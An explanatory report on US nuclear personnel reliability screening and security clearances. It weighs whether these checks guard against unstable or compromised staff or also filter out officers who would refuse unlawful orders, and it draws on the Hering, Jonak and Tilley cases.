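# Personnel Reliability Screening and Security Clearances: Safeguard or Loyalty Filter?

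## What is vetting meant to prevent, and why can it also remove people who would refuse?

Vetting is an official check of a person's fitness for a position of trust, before they take the job or while they hold it. Governments vet people who look after nuclear weapons, read secret files or have access to other things that could do great harm if misused. The United States has two large systems for this. A security clearance is an official finding that a person may have access to classified information at a stated level. The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) certifies people for nuclear weapons duties and evaluates them for as long as they keep those duties.

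Few people would give a launch key to someone in the middle of a breakdown, or a codebook to someone paid by a hostile state. But a check strict enough to keep those people out can also keep out a potential refuser, meaning a person who would decline to carry out or approve an order they judged unlawful or gravely wrong. American military rules require troops to refuse some orders, so a screen that selects against refusal works against a duty that the same armed forces teach.

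### Four things a screen can test

Officials who vet someone may be assessing competence and stability, vulnerability to coercion or bribery, allegiance to the state, or willingness to obey. A person can fail any one of these tests and pass the rest, but the tests are easy to confuse because an obviously bad candidate tends to fail several at once.

Vetting routinely checks whether people are stable enough to do their jobs. When the US Air Force had 550 intercontinental missiles, front-line supervisors had to certify each day that marriage troubles, money worries or medication were not distracting their crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fitness for Duty’ a Daily Issue*. "If your mind is on your dog, we don't need you today," said Colonel Roger Burg, who commanded a missile operations group. An officer whose dog has just died may be patriotic, solvent and obedient but still unfit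 to be at the console that day.

Vetting for exposure to coercion looks for ways someone else could gain a hold over an employee. A foreign intelligence service could gain one over a skilled, steady and loyal technician by offering to pay off their gambling debts. Vetting for allegiance addresses a different risk. A steady, debt-free analyst might copy files for another government out of conviction, and hide it by doing everything a supervisor asks.

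A calm, solvent, patriotic naval officer might still refuse to fire on survivors in the water after their ship had sunk. Anyone screening for people who do as they are told would reject this officer, but anyone screening for people who obey lawful orders would not, because firing on the shipwrecked is a textbook example of an illegal order. "Willingness to obey" can refer to either trait, and a person may have only one of them. Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, cites a survey of more than 700 American paratroopers from the late 1970s. The soldiers most committed to the military as an institution were the most likely to endorse complying with legal orders, even immoral ones, but they did not endorse complying with definitely illegal orders such as taking part in war crimes. These were questionnaire answers, not conduct under fire, but they count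 against the idea that the most dependable soldier is the one who will do anything.

### Use without authority, and failure to act

Anyone who controls a very dangerous weapon has to worry that someone will use it without authority, or that nobody will act on a valid order. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the "always/never" dilemma. As the defence-policy outlet War on the Rocks puts it, the weapons should always launch on a legitimate order and never without one. The "always" requirement comes from deterrence, the hope that an enemy will not attack if retaliation is certain. The weapons therefore have to launch on order even after a surprise attack, when communications are damaged and leaders are dead or hard to find.

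The nuclear weapons scholar Scott Sagan thought that political leaders had asked the military commands "to do the impossible". In the passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he describes forces that had to be ready to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, at any hour of any day. That readiness conflicts with the need to prevent accidental or unauthorised use. War on the Rocks' *Donald Trump and Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* argues that safeguards against such use tend to make weapons less reliable when their use is ordered, and for that reason opposes a rule that several officials must approve a launch.

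Current policy contains this dilemma. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the instruction that governs the safety, security and control of American nuclear weapons, defines "use control" as the measures that allow authorised use and prevent or delay unauthorised use. It also makes the president the sole authority for using the weapons and counts any detonation the president has not authorised as "deliberate unauthorized use".

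Screening for stability guards mainly against use without authority, such as by a missile officer who has a breakdown or a guard who wants a warhead for their own purposes. Screening for obedience guards against failure to act. The division is rough, since a person having a breakdown may also freeze when a real order comes. Whether a use counts as unauthorized depends on who gave the order. One of the department's four safety standards forbids deliberate arming or launch "except upon execution of emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority". A launch that the president orders for a criminal purpose, or in a state of delusion, is not "unauthorized" in this sense, so the controls against unauthorized use do nothing to stop it. If anything stops it, it will be a person who refuses to carry it out. An engineer working only on the "always" half of the problem would have to count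 that refusal as a failure.

### Two people, and a code that matches

Screening is never the only protection. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* describes the two-person rule as a way to ensure that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. A 2013 U.S. Air Force instruction requires a team of at least two people, each with PRP certification, nuclear safety training, and enough knowledge of the task to spot an incorrect act promptly. A violation occurs once a lone individual in a restricted zone has the opportunity to tamper, even if they touch nothing.

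Missile silos enforce the rule physically by requiring two keys, set too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed, as The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains. The Defense Department also bars anyone who has studied how an attacker might get round a weapon's protections from two-person teams with access to a weapon, however well that person has done in vetting. These rules make it much harder for one malicious or unstable person to cause a detonation. The two-key requirement also lets each member of a launch crew hold up that crew's part in an authorised launch by not turning a key, which is why a planner worried about retaliation cares what the crew would do.

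Authentication checks that an order comes from the person entitled to give it. The president carries secret codes that prove his identity to the military. The order then goes out as a coded message, and the crew compares part of it with codes they keep locked up. If the two match, the order is valid.

A matching code confirms who sent a launch order, but very little else. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) describes a president who must decide whether an attack is real while missiles are apparently on the way. Internal failures have caused false warnings before, and advisers may be hard to reach. The order must then travel quickly to the forces. A study of how successive administrations dealt with nuclear weapons, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025), found that presidents consulted advisers but did not always follow their advice. The crew receiving the order can check the code but cannot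 see how the president reached the decision.

### The duty to refuse and the presumption of lawfulness

*How a Nazi trial ended the just-following-orders defense for US troops* (Sisk, 2025) recounts that after the Nuremberg trials, American policy recognised a duty to disobey orders that a person "of ordinary sense and understanding" would know to be illegal. Under the Pentagon's current Law of War Manual, reprinted in The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), members of the armed forces must refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. The manual's examples are orders to fire on the shipwrecked and to kill defenceless people who have surrendered and are under effective control.

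The same passage limits the duty. Subordinates need not screen their superiors' orders for questionable points of law, and they may presume an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary. Under the rules for courts-martial, someone who commits a crime under orders likewise has a defence, unless they knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known.

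The person who refuses an order takes the risk. Willfully disobeying a superior officer's lawful command is a crime, and in wartime the maximum punishment is death. A military judge decides afterwards whether the order was lawful. The law offers little guidance to someone deciding whether to refuse. Maurer points out that American military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order, and that the military criminal code punishes disobeying lawful orders but does not make obeying an unlawful one a separate offence. The duty to refuse rests on policy, training and professional custom. Officers and enlisted members both swear to support and defend the Constitution, but only enlisted members also swear to obey the president and the officers above them. Retired Lieutenant General Mark Hertling, whom Maurer quotes, believes that the officers' oath omits this promise deliberately, and that officers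 are supposed to judge whether their orders are legal.

Service members can recognize an illegal order more easily when it calls for a massacre than in most real cases. Ghiotto (2025) discusses Justice Sonia Sotomayor's hypothetical in which a president orders a Navy commando team to kill a political rival. Most people would call that order plainly illegal, but Ghiotto argues that a president could defend it by claiming constitutional power or authority from Congress, and that service members lack the tools to see through the claim.

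International law draws a similar line. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, superior orders excuse a crime only if the person was legally obliged to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful (the text is reproduced in *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*). Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium* explains that the article was a compromise, since one camp at the negotiations wanted no such excuse for international crimes. The United States has not joined the treaty. Article 33 deals only with who can escape punishment, but training material from the ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, says soldiers must refuse a command they believe to be unlawful, while acknowledging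 that this is far harder to do than to say.

### Why automation raises the stakes

Since September 2025, US forces have been attacking boats they say are carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the Pacific. *UN report says drug boat strikes are war crimes* (Campbell, 2026) puts the death toll at 223 people in at least 68 strikes. A United Nations expert found reasonable grounds to regard the killings as murder, but the Trump administration maintains that they are lawful acts in an armed conflict. An order to carry out such a strike is the kind that the presumption covers, and refusing it can end a career.

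Yet many people are in a position to object to a strike. Wes Bryant, who controlled hundreds of air strikes for the Air Force, told Campbell that intelligence staff, strike controllers, commanders and military lawyers can all take part in a deliberate strike before anyone fires. "Anyone can stand up," Bryant said, and object. Not all of them know enough to do so. A door gunner, according to a remark Campbell quotes, may know almost nothing about what is going on except that the targets are supposed traffickers. But if a personnel office had quietly removed one analyst who had doubts, a lawyer, a controller and a commander could still have objected.

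Automated force changes that. The term covers weapons or policing systems in which machines find targets, recommend action or act, with few people involved. It is broader than "autonomous weapons", which has no agreed meaning even as the Pentagon pushes AI into its weapons, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. When software does the watching and sorting, the only people left may be a few in approval positions, who must consent before force is used. Under the law, somebody is still expected to notice mistakes. Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* includes a duty to do everything feasible to call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

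An official who wanted only compliant people could hardly arrange that across an army, but could fill five approver posts with them through a few appointments. Having so few approvers also strengthens the case for vetting, because one unstable or bribed approver out of five can do far more harm than one such soldier among thousands. A government therefore has to address both risks.

### Safeguard or loyalty filter

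People who regard vetting as a safeguard start from civilian control. Voters choose the leaders who decide when to use force. An officer who obeys only the lawful orders he agrees with substitutes his judgement for theirs. Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, takes this danger seriously and cites a warning from Risa Brooks, Jim Golby and Heidi Urben about officers who are increasingly willing "to pick and choose". On this view, careful screening does not require anyone to commit a crime, because the duty to refuse clearly illegal orders remains. It keeps out people who are unstable, compromised or hostile. It may also turn away someone who cannot say whether they would do the job, since nobody has a right to hold a launch key.

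Critics who see vetting as a loyalty filter object to who does the judging and how loose the standards are, though they accept that it should keep out drunks and spies. Words like "reliable" and "trustworthy" can be interpreted broadly, and the officials who apply them answer to the leaders whose orders might one day need refusing. Shulkitas, who worries about a force that will carry out any order as much as about one that refuses too readily, lists loyalty tests disguised as routine personnel actions among the steps that can be individually legal but corrosive in combination. Critics can cite Maurer's report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025, having called them potential "roadblocks". Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* that military leaders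 have to be able to challenge questionable orders without fear of retaliation. A loyalty filter can arise without a plan, because if people who ask awkward questions keep losing their posts, those who stay will mostly be people who had no questions or who learned not to ask them.

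## How does the nuclear Personnel Reliability Program decide who is reliable?

The Personnel Reliability Program dates from the early 1960s, when the United States kept many of its newest nuclear weapons on high alert. These were "sealed-pit" weapons, built with the nuclear material already inside the high explosive, so an accident could scatter plutonium. In October 1961 the Sandia Corporation, which managed one of the weapons laboratories, reported on how to keep them safe and under control. According to the National Security Archive, which has posted the declassified report, Sandia and other laboratories worried about accidental human actions and deliberate unauthorized use as well as faulty equipment.

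*On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), written at the RAND Corporation, had already proposed guarding against unauthorized use with locks on the weapons and sensors that would keep a warhead from firing without formal authorization. Locks stop people who don't have the code but not those whose job is to hold it, so someone still has to decide who gets that job.

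The program screens people on entry and then keeps watching them, because people who seem stable at first can become unstable later. The physician Herbert Abrams (1986), in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, quotes a 1963 observation that the Navy's most dangerous situations had involved people who showed no sign of psychiatric disturbance when they were first assigned. The work itself can wear people down. Abrams estimated that missile crew members spent up to a year of a normal four-year tour in underground launch centers, with little to do. Submarine crews lived on an 18-hour cycle that the human body cannot adjust to, and many suffered from insomnia and emotional disturbance.

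The Personnel Reliability Program covered 119,625 people in 1975 and 66,510 in 1990, according to Abrams (1991) in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*. He attributed the drop to fewer weapons, fewer storage sites and automated security systems that needed fewer guards.

The Pentagon has rewritten the rules several times. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (1993) replaced a 1985 directive. The department's current manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), replaced a 2006 regulation. Its latest amendment, Change 4 of May 2022, only updated references and office names. The department now also calls itself the Department of War, and its official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still listed that version in an edition with entries as late as July 2026. The Air Force has added its own detailed rules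 in the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024).

### Who needs certification

Only people in designated posts need certification, and commanders must keep those posts to the minimum the mission requires. Each post is either "critical" or "controlled", depending on the access and technical knowledge it involves. The Department of Defense manual defines "access" as the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, a critical component or the materials that control its use. "Technical knowledge" is knowing how to do this undetected in a way that could arm, release, disable or detonate the weapon, or make it work less well.

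A person with both access and technical knowledge holds a critical position. So does anyone who can directly or indirectly cause a launch, or who handles the codes and messages that authorize one. People with access but no technical knowledge hold controlled positions, as do armed guards and those who control entry to weapons areas.

| Who | What they can do | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber pilots, missile crew members | Deliver or launch a weapon | Critical |
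| Staff who control authenticators or emergency action messages | Verify or pass on a launch order | Critical |
| Maintenance staff with technical knowledge | Interfere with a weapon unnoticed | Critical |
| Crane and vehicle operators | Handle or move a weapon | Controlled |
| Armed guards, alarm monitors | Protect a weapon or control who reaches it | Controlled |
| Operators of lethal denial systems | Use deadly force against intruders | Controlled |
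| Clerks and cooks without access | None of these | No certification |

People who handle launch orders count as critical even if they never go near a warhead. The category includes anyone with access to both the coding and authentication process and a means of sending an order to release weapons or call off a strike. People in designated command-and-control posts are also subject to random polygraph examinations about espionage and related matters.

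Lethal denial systems guard stored weapons, and some of their operators work remotely. These operators need only the lower category of certification, as crane operators do, because the category depends on what someone could do to a nuclear weapon, not on whether they could kill people in other ways. In the Air Force, career security troops, including those who operate these systems, go through a parallel program, Arming and Use of Force. The Department of the Air Force describes the two programs as functionally the same in their essential elements but administratively different.

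The manual applies to Defense Department organizations and, through contracts, to the department's suppliers. NATO allies whose troops have access to American nuclear weapons must run an equivalent program. The president, who alone can order the use of these weapons, needs no certification.

### One candidate's path

When a lieutenant already serving in the Air Force is assigned to a missile crew, a critical position, her checks begin before she moves. A central office at the Air Force Personnel Center has 60 days from the notice of her assignment to review her against the same standards that apply at her new base. At her rank, the office may refuse her without consulting her future commander.

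If she passes, the decision moves to a certifying official at the new base. Colón-Francia and Fortner (2014), in *AF improves its personnel reliability program*, report that this is normally a commander. The official first confirms her security clearance. She needs eligibility for Top Secret information, which is based on the more demanding of two levels of background investigation, whereas a controlled position requires only Secret. The Air Force also enrolls her in continuous vetting, which automatically checks records on cleared people, and collects a new security questionnaire every five years.

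Sometimes the unit needs a candidate before the investigators have finished. The certifying official can then grant her an interim certification if she already holds a lower or older clearance and has had no long break in service. Entry lists mark her as interim, and she may not form a two-person team with anyone else who has interim status.

A "competent medical authority", a health care provider with special training in the program, next reviews her medical records, including mental health and dental files. The provider alone decides which details bear on her suitability and passes them to the certifying official, who decides what to do about them. If the records are inadequate, the provider must evaluate her in person, with a mental health consultation if one seems necessary. Abrams complained in 1991 that the Pentagon had not adopted proposals to have a physician examine every candidate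 and to use standardized psychological tests. The current manual requires neither.

The certifying official also reviews the candidate's personnel file in detail, along with other official records and whatever people on the base know about her reliability. She takes a drug test within 30 duty days before or after her initial certification, and another every calendar year. She also has to show the potential to do the technical work the job requires.

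Last, the official interviews her in person. This interview must be separate from any routine welcome briefing for new arrivals. The manual requires the official to explain why her work matters, what standards apply, and that she will have to report on herself while her peers report on her. It doesn't list any questions to ask, so the official decides what else to discuss. The Air Force's codes for recording why someone lost or was refused certification include "Personnel Interview".

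The official then decides whether to certify her, using what the manual calls "an overall common sense judgment". The official considers her as a whole, and a single bad fact does not usually disqualify her. If the official judges her reliable, she is certified in writing and can start work.

### Reports from superiors, peers and oneself

Once certified, she is under what the manual calls continuing evaluation. Her certifying official must have enough personal contact with her to continually judge her performance and reliability. Colón-Francia and Fortner note that the standards apply on and off duty. She must also agree to let officials look at her medical, police, employment and credit records.

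Much of the information about a person in the program has to come from other people. Supervisors must report anything that might affect her reliability. She must do the same for herself, including any treatment off base, and for colleagues in the program. She must also tell medical staff that she is in the program before they treat her. If a doctor prescribes a sedative, narcotic or psychoactive drug that could cloud her decisions, the certifying official must hear about it immediately. After more than 60 days away on deployment or leave where nobody could observe her, she has a records review and another interview.

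Under the Department of the Air Force rules, failing to make a required report may cast doubt on a person's own reliability. This makes sense when a crew member notices that a partner has been drinking. It is less clear what should happen when the partner wonders aloud whether a launch order might come from a president who has lost his mind. Neither manual lists moral or legal doubt among the things to report, but the reporting duty covers any "behavior or circumstance" that may affect reliability, and a cautious colleague might decide that such doubt qualifies.

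### Conduct, attitude and confidence

Everyone in the program has to meet four qualifying criteria. They must:

1. be dependable, mentally alert and technically proficient;
2. adapt to changes at work, including emergencies;
3. be emotionally stable and get along with others, show integrity and good judgment, and hold allegiance to the United States;
4. bring to the job "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".

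The only allegiance in this list is to the country. The four criteria do not mention obedience or loyalty to a president or a policy. Someone who might refuse an order could have all the integrity and judgment the program requires, and would probably need both to refuse. The requirement of a positive attitude is more difficult. The manual does not define it, so one commander could take it to mean that a person turns up rested, follows the checklists and does not resent the posting, while another could take it to mean having no reservations about launching.

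Certifying officials apply the criteria by working through nine "suitability factors". Seven concern conduct that tends to leave evidence: money problems, crime, drug misuse, alcohol, sexual harassment and assault, security violations, and misuse of computer systems. Under each factor, the manual lists what counts against a person and what counts in their favor. Someone deep in debt, for example, can show that a divorce or a medical emergency caused the debt, or that they have started to repay their creditors. A second official could check the first one's judgment by reading the same bank statements.

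The remaining criteria are personal conduct and "emotional, mental, and personality disorders", and both mix evidence with impressions. Under personal conduct, the official considers lying, repeated rule-breaking and association with criminals, but also the official's own "loss of confidence" in the person. The entries for mental disorders include a professional's opinion that someone has a condition affecting their judgment, a failure to take prescribed medication, and a pattern of aggressive or unstable behavior. The last entry, "poor attitude or lack of motivation", doesn't require a clinician's diagnosis, so a healthy officer who has lost faith in nuclear deterrence could be classified under a psychiatric heading.

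Attitude has been a ground for removal for decades. Abrams listed it in 1991, along with behavior that showed contempt for law and authority, and counted 10,132 decertifications for attitude between 1978 and 1989. His figures do not separate people who were bored or careless from any who had moral doubts.

Even that count would be harder to make today. The Pentagon's recommended form for annual statistics has lines for personal conduct and mental disorders, but none for attitude or loss of confidence. The Air Force does have a code for "Attitude or Lack of Motivation", within a group that also covers financial trouble and sexual harassment. But this group ranks second to last in the order of precedence when several reasons apply to one person, so the records show almost any other reason instead of an attitude problem.

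Loss of confidence matters more, because it appears in the manual twice. Under personal conduct it is one of several things for the official to weigh. It then turns up again in a short list of conditions that must end a person's certification:

- failing or skipping treatment for an alcohol use disorder;
- trafficking in, growing, making or selling illegal drugs;
- ever having used a drug that could cause flashbacks;
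- a diagnosis of severe substance use disorder;
- loss of the certifying official's confidence;
- revocation of the person's security clearance.

Five of these are facts that an outsider could verify, but the sixth is the deciding official's state of mind. Once the official has lost confidence, decertification is mandatory, and the mitigating circumstances listed elsewhere in the manual can no longer prevent it. In practice, the official decides when this formally binding rule applies.

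Leaving this much room for judgment is defensible, because no list can describe every dangerous person in advance, and a commander may have good reason to distrust someone long before there is proof. Wrongly removing a sound officer deprives the Air Force of a trained crew member and the officer of a job, but keeping a dangerous one could do far more harm. If officials had to prove every suspicion, they would keep some people who ought to go. The cases the program missed, discussed in a later section, suggest that this has happened even without that requirement.

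The argument is strongest when the official suspects drinking, violence or mental collapse. It is much weaker when the official lost confidence because the officer asked whether an order would be lawful. That officer has shown no sign of instability, and the official is judging whether someone who asks such questions can be trusted to act. The criteria do not make asking such questions a reason for removal, but they do not prevent an official from removing someone for it.

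The rules do limit how commanders can use the program. Commands may not add requirements to those in the manual, so a general could not formally introduce a loyalty test, meaning a criterion based on someone's beliefs or attachment to a leader. Officials may not count sexual orientation against anyone. The Air Force, following the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016), does not treat removal as a punishment or a basis for disciplinary action. Under its own rules, commanders also should not use the program as a "quality control tool" to get rid of people merely to avoid risk. These rules help restrain a commander who wants to misuse the system openly, but none of them protects a person who has raised a legal or moral concern. A commander who sincerely finds such a person unreliable would not be breaking any of them.

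### Removal, review and return

If a certifying official has a concern about the lieutenant, he or she can suspend her from nuclear duties without starting to decertify her. Many people can recommend a suspension, but only the certifying official can decide on one. The official must suspend her for suspected suicidal behavior until a mental health assessment is complete. Any alcohol-related incident also requires at least a suspension until the official has looked into it. A suspension lasts up to three months at first, and the official can extend it in three-month steps to a year. In the Air Force, if the problem still affects her reliability by then, she must lose her certification.

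Two officials must agree to decertify the lieutenant. The certifying official decides that she no longer meets the standards and has 15 working days to give her the reasons in writing. A reviewing official then examines the case and has another 15 working days to report the result. The reviewing official may ask the certifying official, the medical authority or the lieutenant for more information "if appropriate". If the reviewing official agrees, she leaves her nuclear post and the decision goes on her permanent record. If the reviewing official disagrees, the Air Force destroys the case file.

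This review is a check against a commander who has the facts wrong or applies a standard that nobody else uses, but it is not independent. The reviewing official is a more senior officer in the same chain of command, is responsible for the same nuclear operations, and will normally have screened and certified the certifying official. When the stated reason is loss of confidence, there may also be few facts to review. A reviewer can ask whether the loss of confidence was reasonable, but the manual provides no test for that.

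She can try to get back into the program. The head of the military service or agency can reinstate people, and the Air Force has given that power to a policy office on its headquarters staff. Her certifying or reviewing official can make the request, or she can ask for reconsideration in writing, with evidence. But her own request must go up the chain of command with recommendations from the two officials who removed her and from the program's manager at her major command, and it goes no further than the headquarters office. The manual requires each service to ensure due process, but neither it nor the Air Force version provides for a hearing, an outside board or a judge.

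An applicant for reinstatement has to show that the reason for their removal no longer exists or, under the Air Force rules, has been mitigated. Under the manual, someone with an alcohol use disorder can do this by completing intensive treatment, complying strictly with aftercare for a year, and receiving a favorable psychological evaluation. There is no comparable route for someone whose commander stopped trusting them. Even successful applicants must repeat the entire initial screening.

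The lieutenant could also lose her post even if her commander has no complaint about her, because losing a security clearance automatically ends PRP certification. For Air Force personnel, adjudicators at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency decide whether to revoke a clearance. They apply separate guidelines and work outside the nuclear chain of command. A certifying official who thinks they made a mistake still cannot keep her on. This rule gives some protection against a commander who overlooks a spy, but it also brings any bias in clearance decisions into the missile force, even if nobody questions the lieutenant's attitude to her work. Decertification does not automatically end her clearance, though the base's security office must be notified if it raises issues relevant to continuous vetting or the insider threat program.

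The Department of Energy, whose laboratories and plants design, build and take apart nuclear weapons, has a similar system called the Human Reliability Program. It requires a Q clearance, roughly equivalent to Top Secret, and random drug and alcohol tests. Supervisors, medical staff, managers and security officials assess each person every year. The medical part includes a psychological evaluation, so workers at a weapons plant are evaluated psychologically more regularly than the PRP manual requires for missile officers. Federal regulations also allow a worker who loses certification to request a hearing before an administrative judge, who works for the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals and not for the supervisor who raised the concern. The judge takes evidence and makes a recommendation to a senior official.

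## What happens to a missile officer who says he might refuse?

An officer who tells the US Air Force that he might not launch his missiles can expect to lose his nuclear duties. During the Cold War he could also lose his career, under an unpublished policy that the Air Force had followed since at least 1963. The policy came to light through student officers who asked a question or reported a doubt during training, without having refused any order.

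### Major Hering's question

Harold Hering, an Air Force major, had flown helicopters under enemy fire to rescue downed pilots in the Vietnam War. Pilots his age were moving to desk jobs, but he wanted to stay near the front line, so in 1973 he went to Vandenberg Air Force Base in California to train as a missile launch officer. In Radiolab's *Nukes* (2017), a radio documentary about his case, he recalls being "very satisfied" with the checks on launch crews. Then the class discussed preemptive strikes, in which the United States would fire first, and Hering realized that nobody had mentioned any check on the president.

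According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?*, Hering asked his instructor privately after the lesson how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". The instructor told him to put the question in writing. In his letter, Hering expressed "a degree of doubt" about whether he might one day have to launch on an unlawful order. He wrote that he would turn his key if ordered, but with "a conflict of conscience", because he would be placing blind faith in one man's health, personality and politics.

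The Air Force took Hering out of training about six days before graduation. His superiors told him to have more faith in the country's leaders. They also told him he had no "need to know" the answer, which is the usual test for access to classified information. A military judge offered to tear up his question so that everyone could forget about it. Hering still wanted an answer and wrote to members of Congress and the president.

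When no answer came, he asked for a different job. Instead, the Air Force withheld his promotion to lieutenant colonel and removed him from flight status, which cost him his flight pay. It then permanently disqualified him from the Human Reliability Program, its version of the PRP at the time, and took away his Top Secret clearance. He told Radiolab that "there's no hope for your career" after that.

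In January 1975 a Board of Inquiry, a panel that hears an officer's case for staying in the service, recommended discharging Hering. The formal ground was failure to demonstrate acceptable qualities of leadership. Hering had argued that his oath required him to carry out only lawful orders, so he had to know whether a launch order was lawful. The Air Force replied that this was beyond his need to know. Hering told an interviewer quoted by Slate that he did have a need to know, "because I am a human being".

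Hering exhausted his appeals, and the Air Force then ordered him to retire. He drove trucks, then worked as a Salvation Army counselor, and for a year he also volunteered on a suicide line. Decades later he told Slate that he had thought his actions were proper "but felt shame", and that he would ask the question again.

The two sides never agreed on what Hering had said. General Russell Dougherty headed the Strategic Air Command, which was in charge of the missiles. He wrote that he had examined the record thoroughly, and that Hering repeatedly said he would turn his key but each time added a condition, such as that he thought the order legal or was convinced that a launch was morally necessary. When Radiolab read this statement to Hering, he called it false and denied ever using those words. His letter partly supports him, since he promised in it to obey, but a commander could have read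 "a degree of doubt" as a condition. In Dougherty's account, Hering wanted the power to veto a launch himself, while Hering said he wanted to be told that someone above him had that power.

### A promise in writing

Some trainees had to sign a promise to launch. Steve Jonak, who trained at Vandenberg as a second lieutenant and later taught math in Missouri, described the procedure to The Kirkwood Call, a student newspaper. Students spent the first two or three days of missile school watching classified films about the effects of nuclear weapons. Each then received an official form containing one sentence. By signing it, the student promised to launch a nuclear weapon, "to the best of my knowledge", if the president gave a valid order. Anyone who would not sign went home and found another career field.

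The last task of the course was to sign a similar form without the words "to the best of my knowledge". Jonak was first in his class with about two weeks to go when he decided he might not be able to sign it. He was so unsure of the consequences that he sounded out an officer anonymously from a series of pay phones in the nearby town, hanging up every few minutes so nobody could trace the call.

When he did come forward, the Air Force put him in monitored quarters with a military policeman as his escort. He thought it feared he would defect to Moscow. The Air Force sent him to a chaplain, psychiatrists and a lawyer. About eight months later, the Strategic Air Command told him that his "influence would be better left to the civilian populace", and he received an honorable discharge. When he later applied for a civilian job at the Defense Mapping Agency, he learned that he was on a list of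 national security risks.

Jonak recalled the forms from memory, so the exact wording may have differed. If he remembered it correctly, what the student promised depends on the meaning of "valid". A student who took it to mean "lawful" could sign in good conscience and still refuse a criminal order. But a launch crew establishes that an order is valid by comparing codes, and by that meaning the student was promising to obey any order that arrived with the right code. That promise conflicts with an officer's duty to refuse clearly illegal orders.

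The form also could not detect a doubter who was willing to sign it. Jonak could have kept quiet, signed the second form and graduated at the top of his class.

### Captain Tilley's week of doubt

Larry Tilley's case left a much fuller public record than Hering's because he took the Air Force to court. According to *Tilley v. United States* (Robinson, 1989), Tilley spent four years as an enlisted technician on a Titan missile crew. He returned to the Air Force in 1972, became an officer and rose to captain. In 1980, his superiors twice recommended him for rapid promotion to major. The Air Force assigned him to missile duty the same year. He tried to get a different assignment, failed, and reported for training.

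At Vandenberg, where he was class leader, Tilley attended briefings on what American weapons would do to civilians. After one briefing in early January 1981, he followed the PRP's self-reporting rule and told two officers about his concerns. He believed the United States might launch an unprovoked first strike, and he morally objected to using nuclear weapons offensively.

The Air Force first tried to clear up the misunderstanding. On January 5, Tilley learned from an officer's briefing on the war plans that an unprovoked first strike would be against American policy. He then told Captain Rowse, who monitored the PRP at the school, that he could "turn the key" on a valid order. Rowse recommended that Tilley stay in the course while the interviews continued. Tilley passed the academic part and his first session in the missile trainer.

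On January 8 the school suspended Tilley anyway. The next day his training commander recommended permanent decertification, assuming that Tilley would insist on knowing the circumstances of a launch before he turned his key. On January 20 a major general decertified him, writing, in the court's paraphrase, that Tilley required "independent agreement with launch decisions". No report of his interviews recorded such a demand.

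If Tilley meant what he told Rowse, he was a false positive, someone a screen rejects even though they lack the trait it is meant to detect. His commanders did not have to prove he was lying, and they may have doubted him because a man whose career is at stake has a reason to say he has changed his mind.

Tilley could no longer wear his missile badge, and he lost his clearance and his chance of a regular commission. In February the Air Force began discharge proceedings for "substandard performance of duty". The evidence against him at the Board of Inquiry in July was the decertification papers and testimony from three superior officers that they would not want him under their command. A supervising officer testified that disqualification from missiles amounted to disqualification from any Air Force duty, because "the stigma is too great to overcome". Tilley repeated that he would carry out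 a properly authenticated order. A lieutenant colonel who had supervised him told the board that worries about nuclear weapons were common among people in missile training. The board voted against Tilley, and he left the Air Force in November 1981 with an honorable discharge.

In February 1984 he applied to the Air Force Board for Correction of Military Records, which can recommend that the service undo errors and injustices. Its members unanimously recommended voiding the discharge and reinstating him. They found that a few expressions of doubt were not enough to show substandard performance, particularly after 12 outstanding years, and that the Air Force should have moved him to another field.

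In May 1986 Assistant Secretary Tidal McCoy overruled them. In a memorandum quoted at length in *Gifford v. United States*, McCoy argued that an officer who claims a right "to pick and choose among lawful orders" has failed as a leader, however moral his reasons. He wrote that the Air Force had treated such officers as subject to discharge since at least 1963. It had separated 49 missile officers for moral compunction in fiscal years 1979 through 1985, about seven a year. McCoy concluded that Tilley had received the same treatment as everyone else.

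The figure of 49 covers only missile officers who had to leave the Air Force, so it excludes those who lost a nuclear post but stayed in the Air Force, and those who had doubts but said nothing. It is still much more specific than Abrams's count of decertifications for attitude, which does not separate moral objectors from the rest.

### Removal without punishment

Tilley sued in the Claims Court, which hears claims for money against the federal government, and won in 1989. Judge Robinson distinguished between keeping an officer out of a missile silo and removing him from the Air Force.

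The court agreed entirely with the Air Force about who may serve in a missile silo. In a footnote, *Tilley v. United States* rules out "any wavering or hesitation" when an officer receives an authentic order. A launch officer may not insist that the strike be retaliatory, that the target be military or that the weapons produce little radiation. The Air Force may exclude someone from launch duty even after he has argued persuasively that his doubts are gone.

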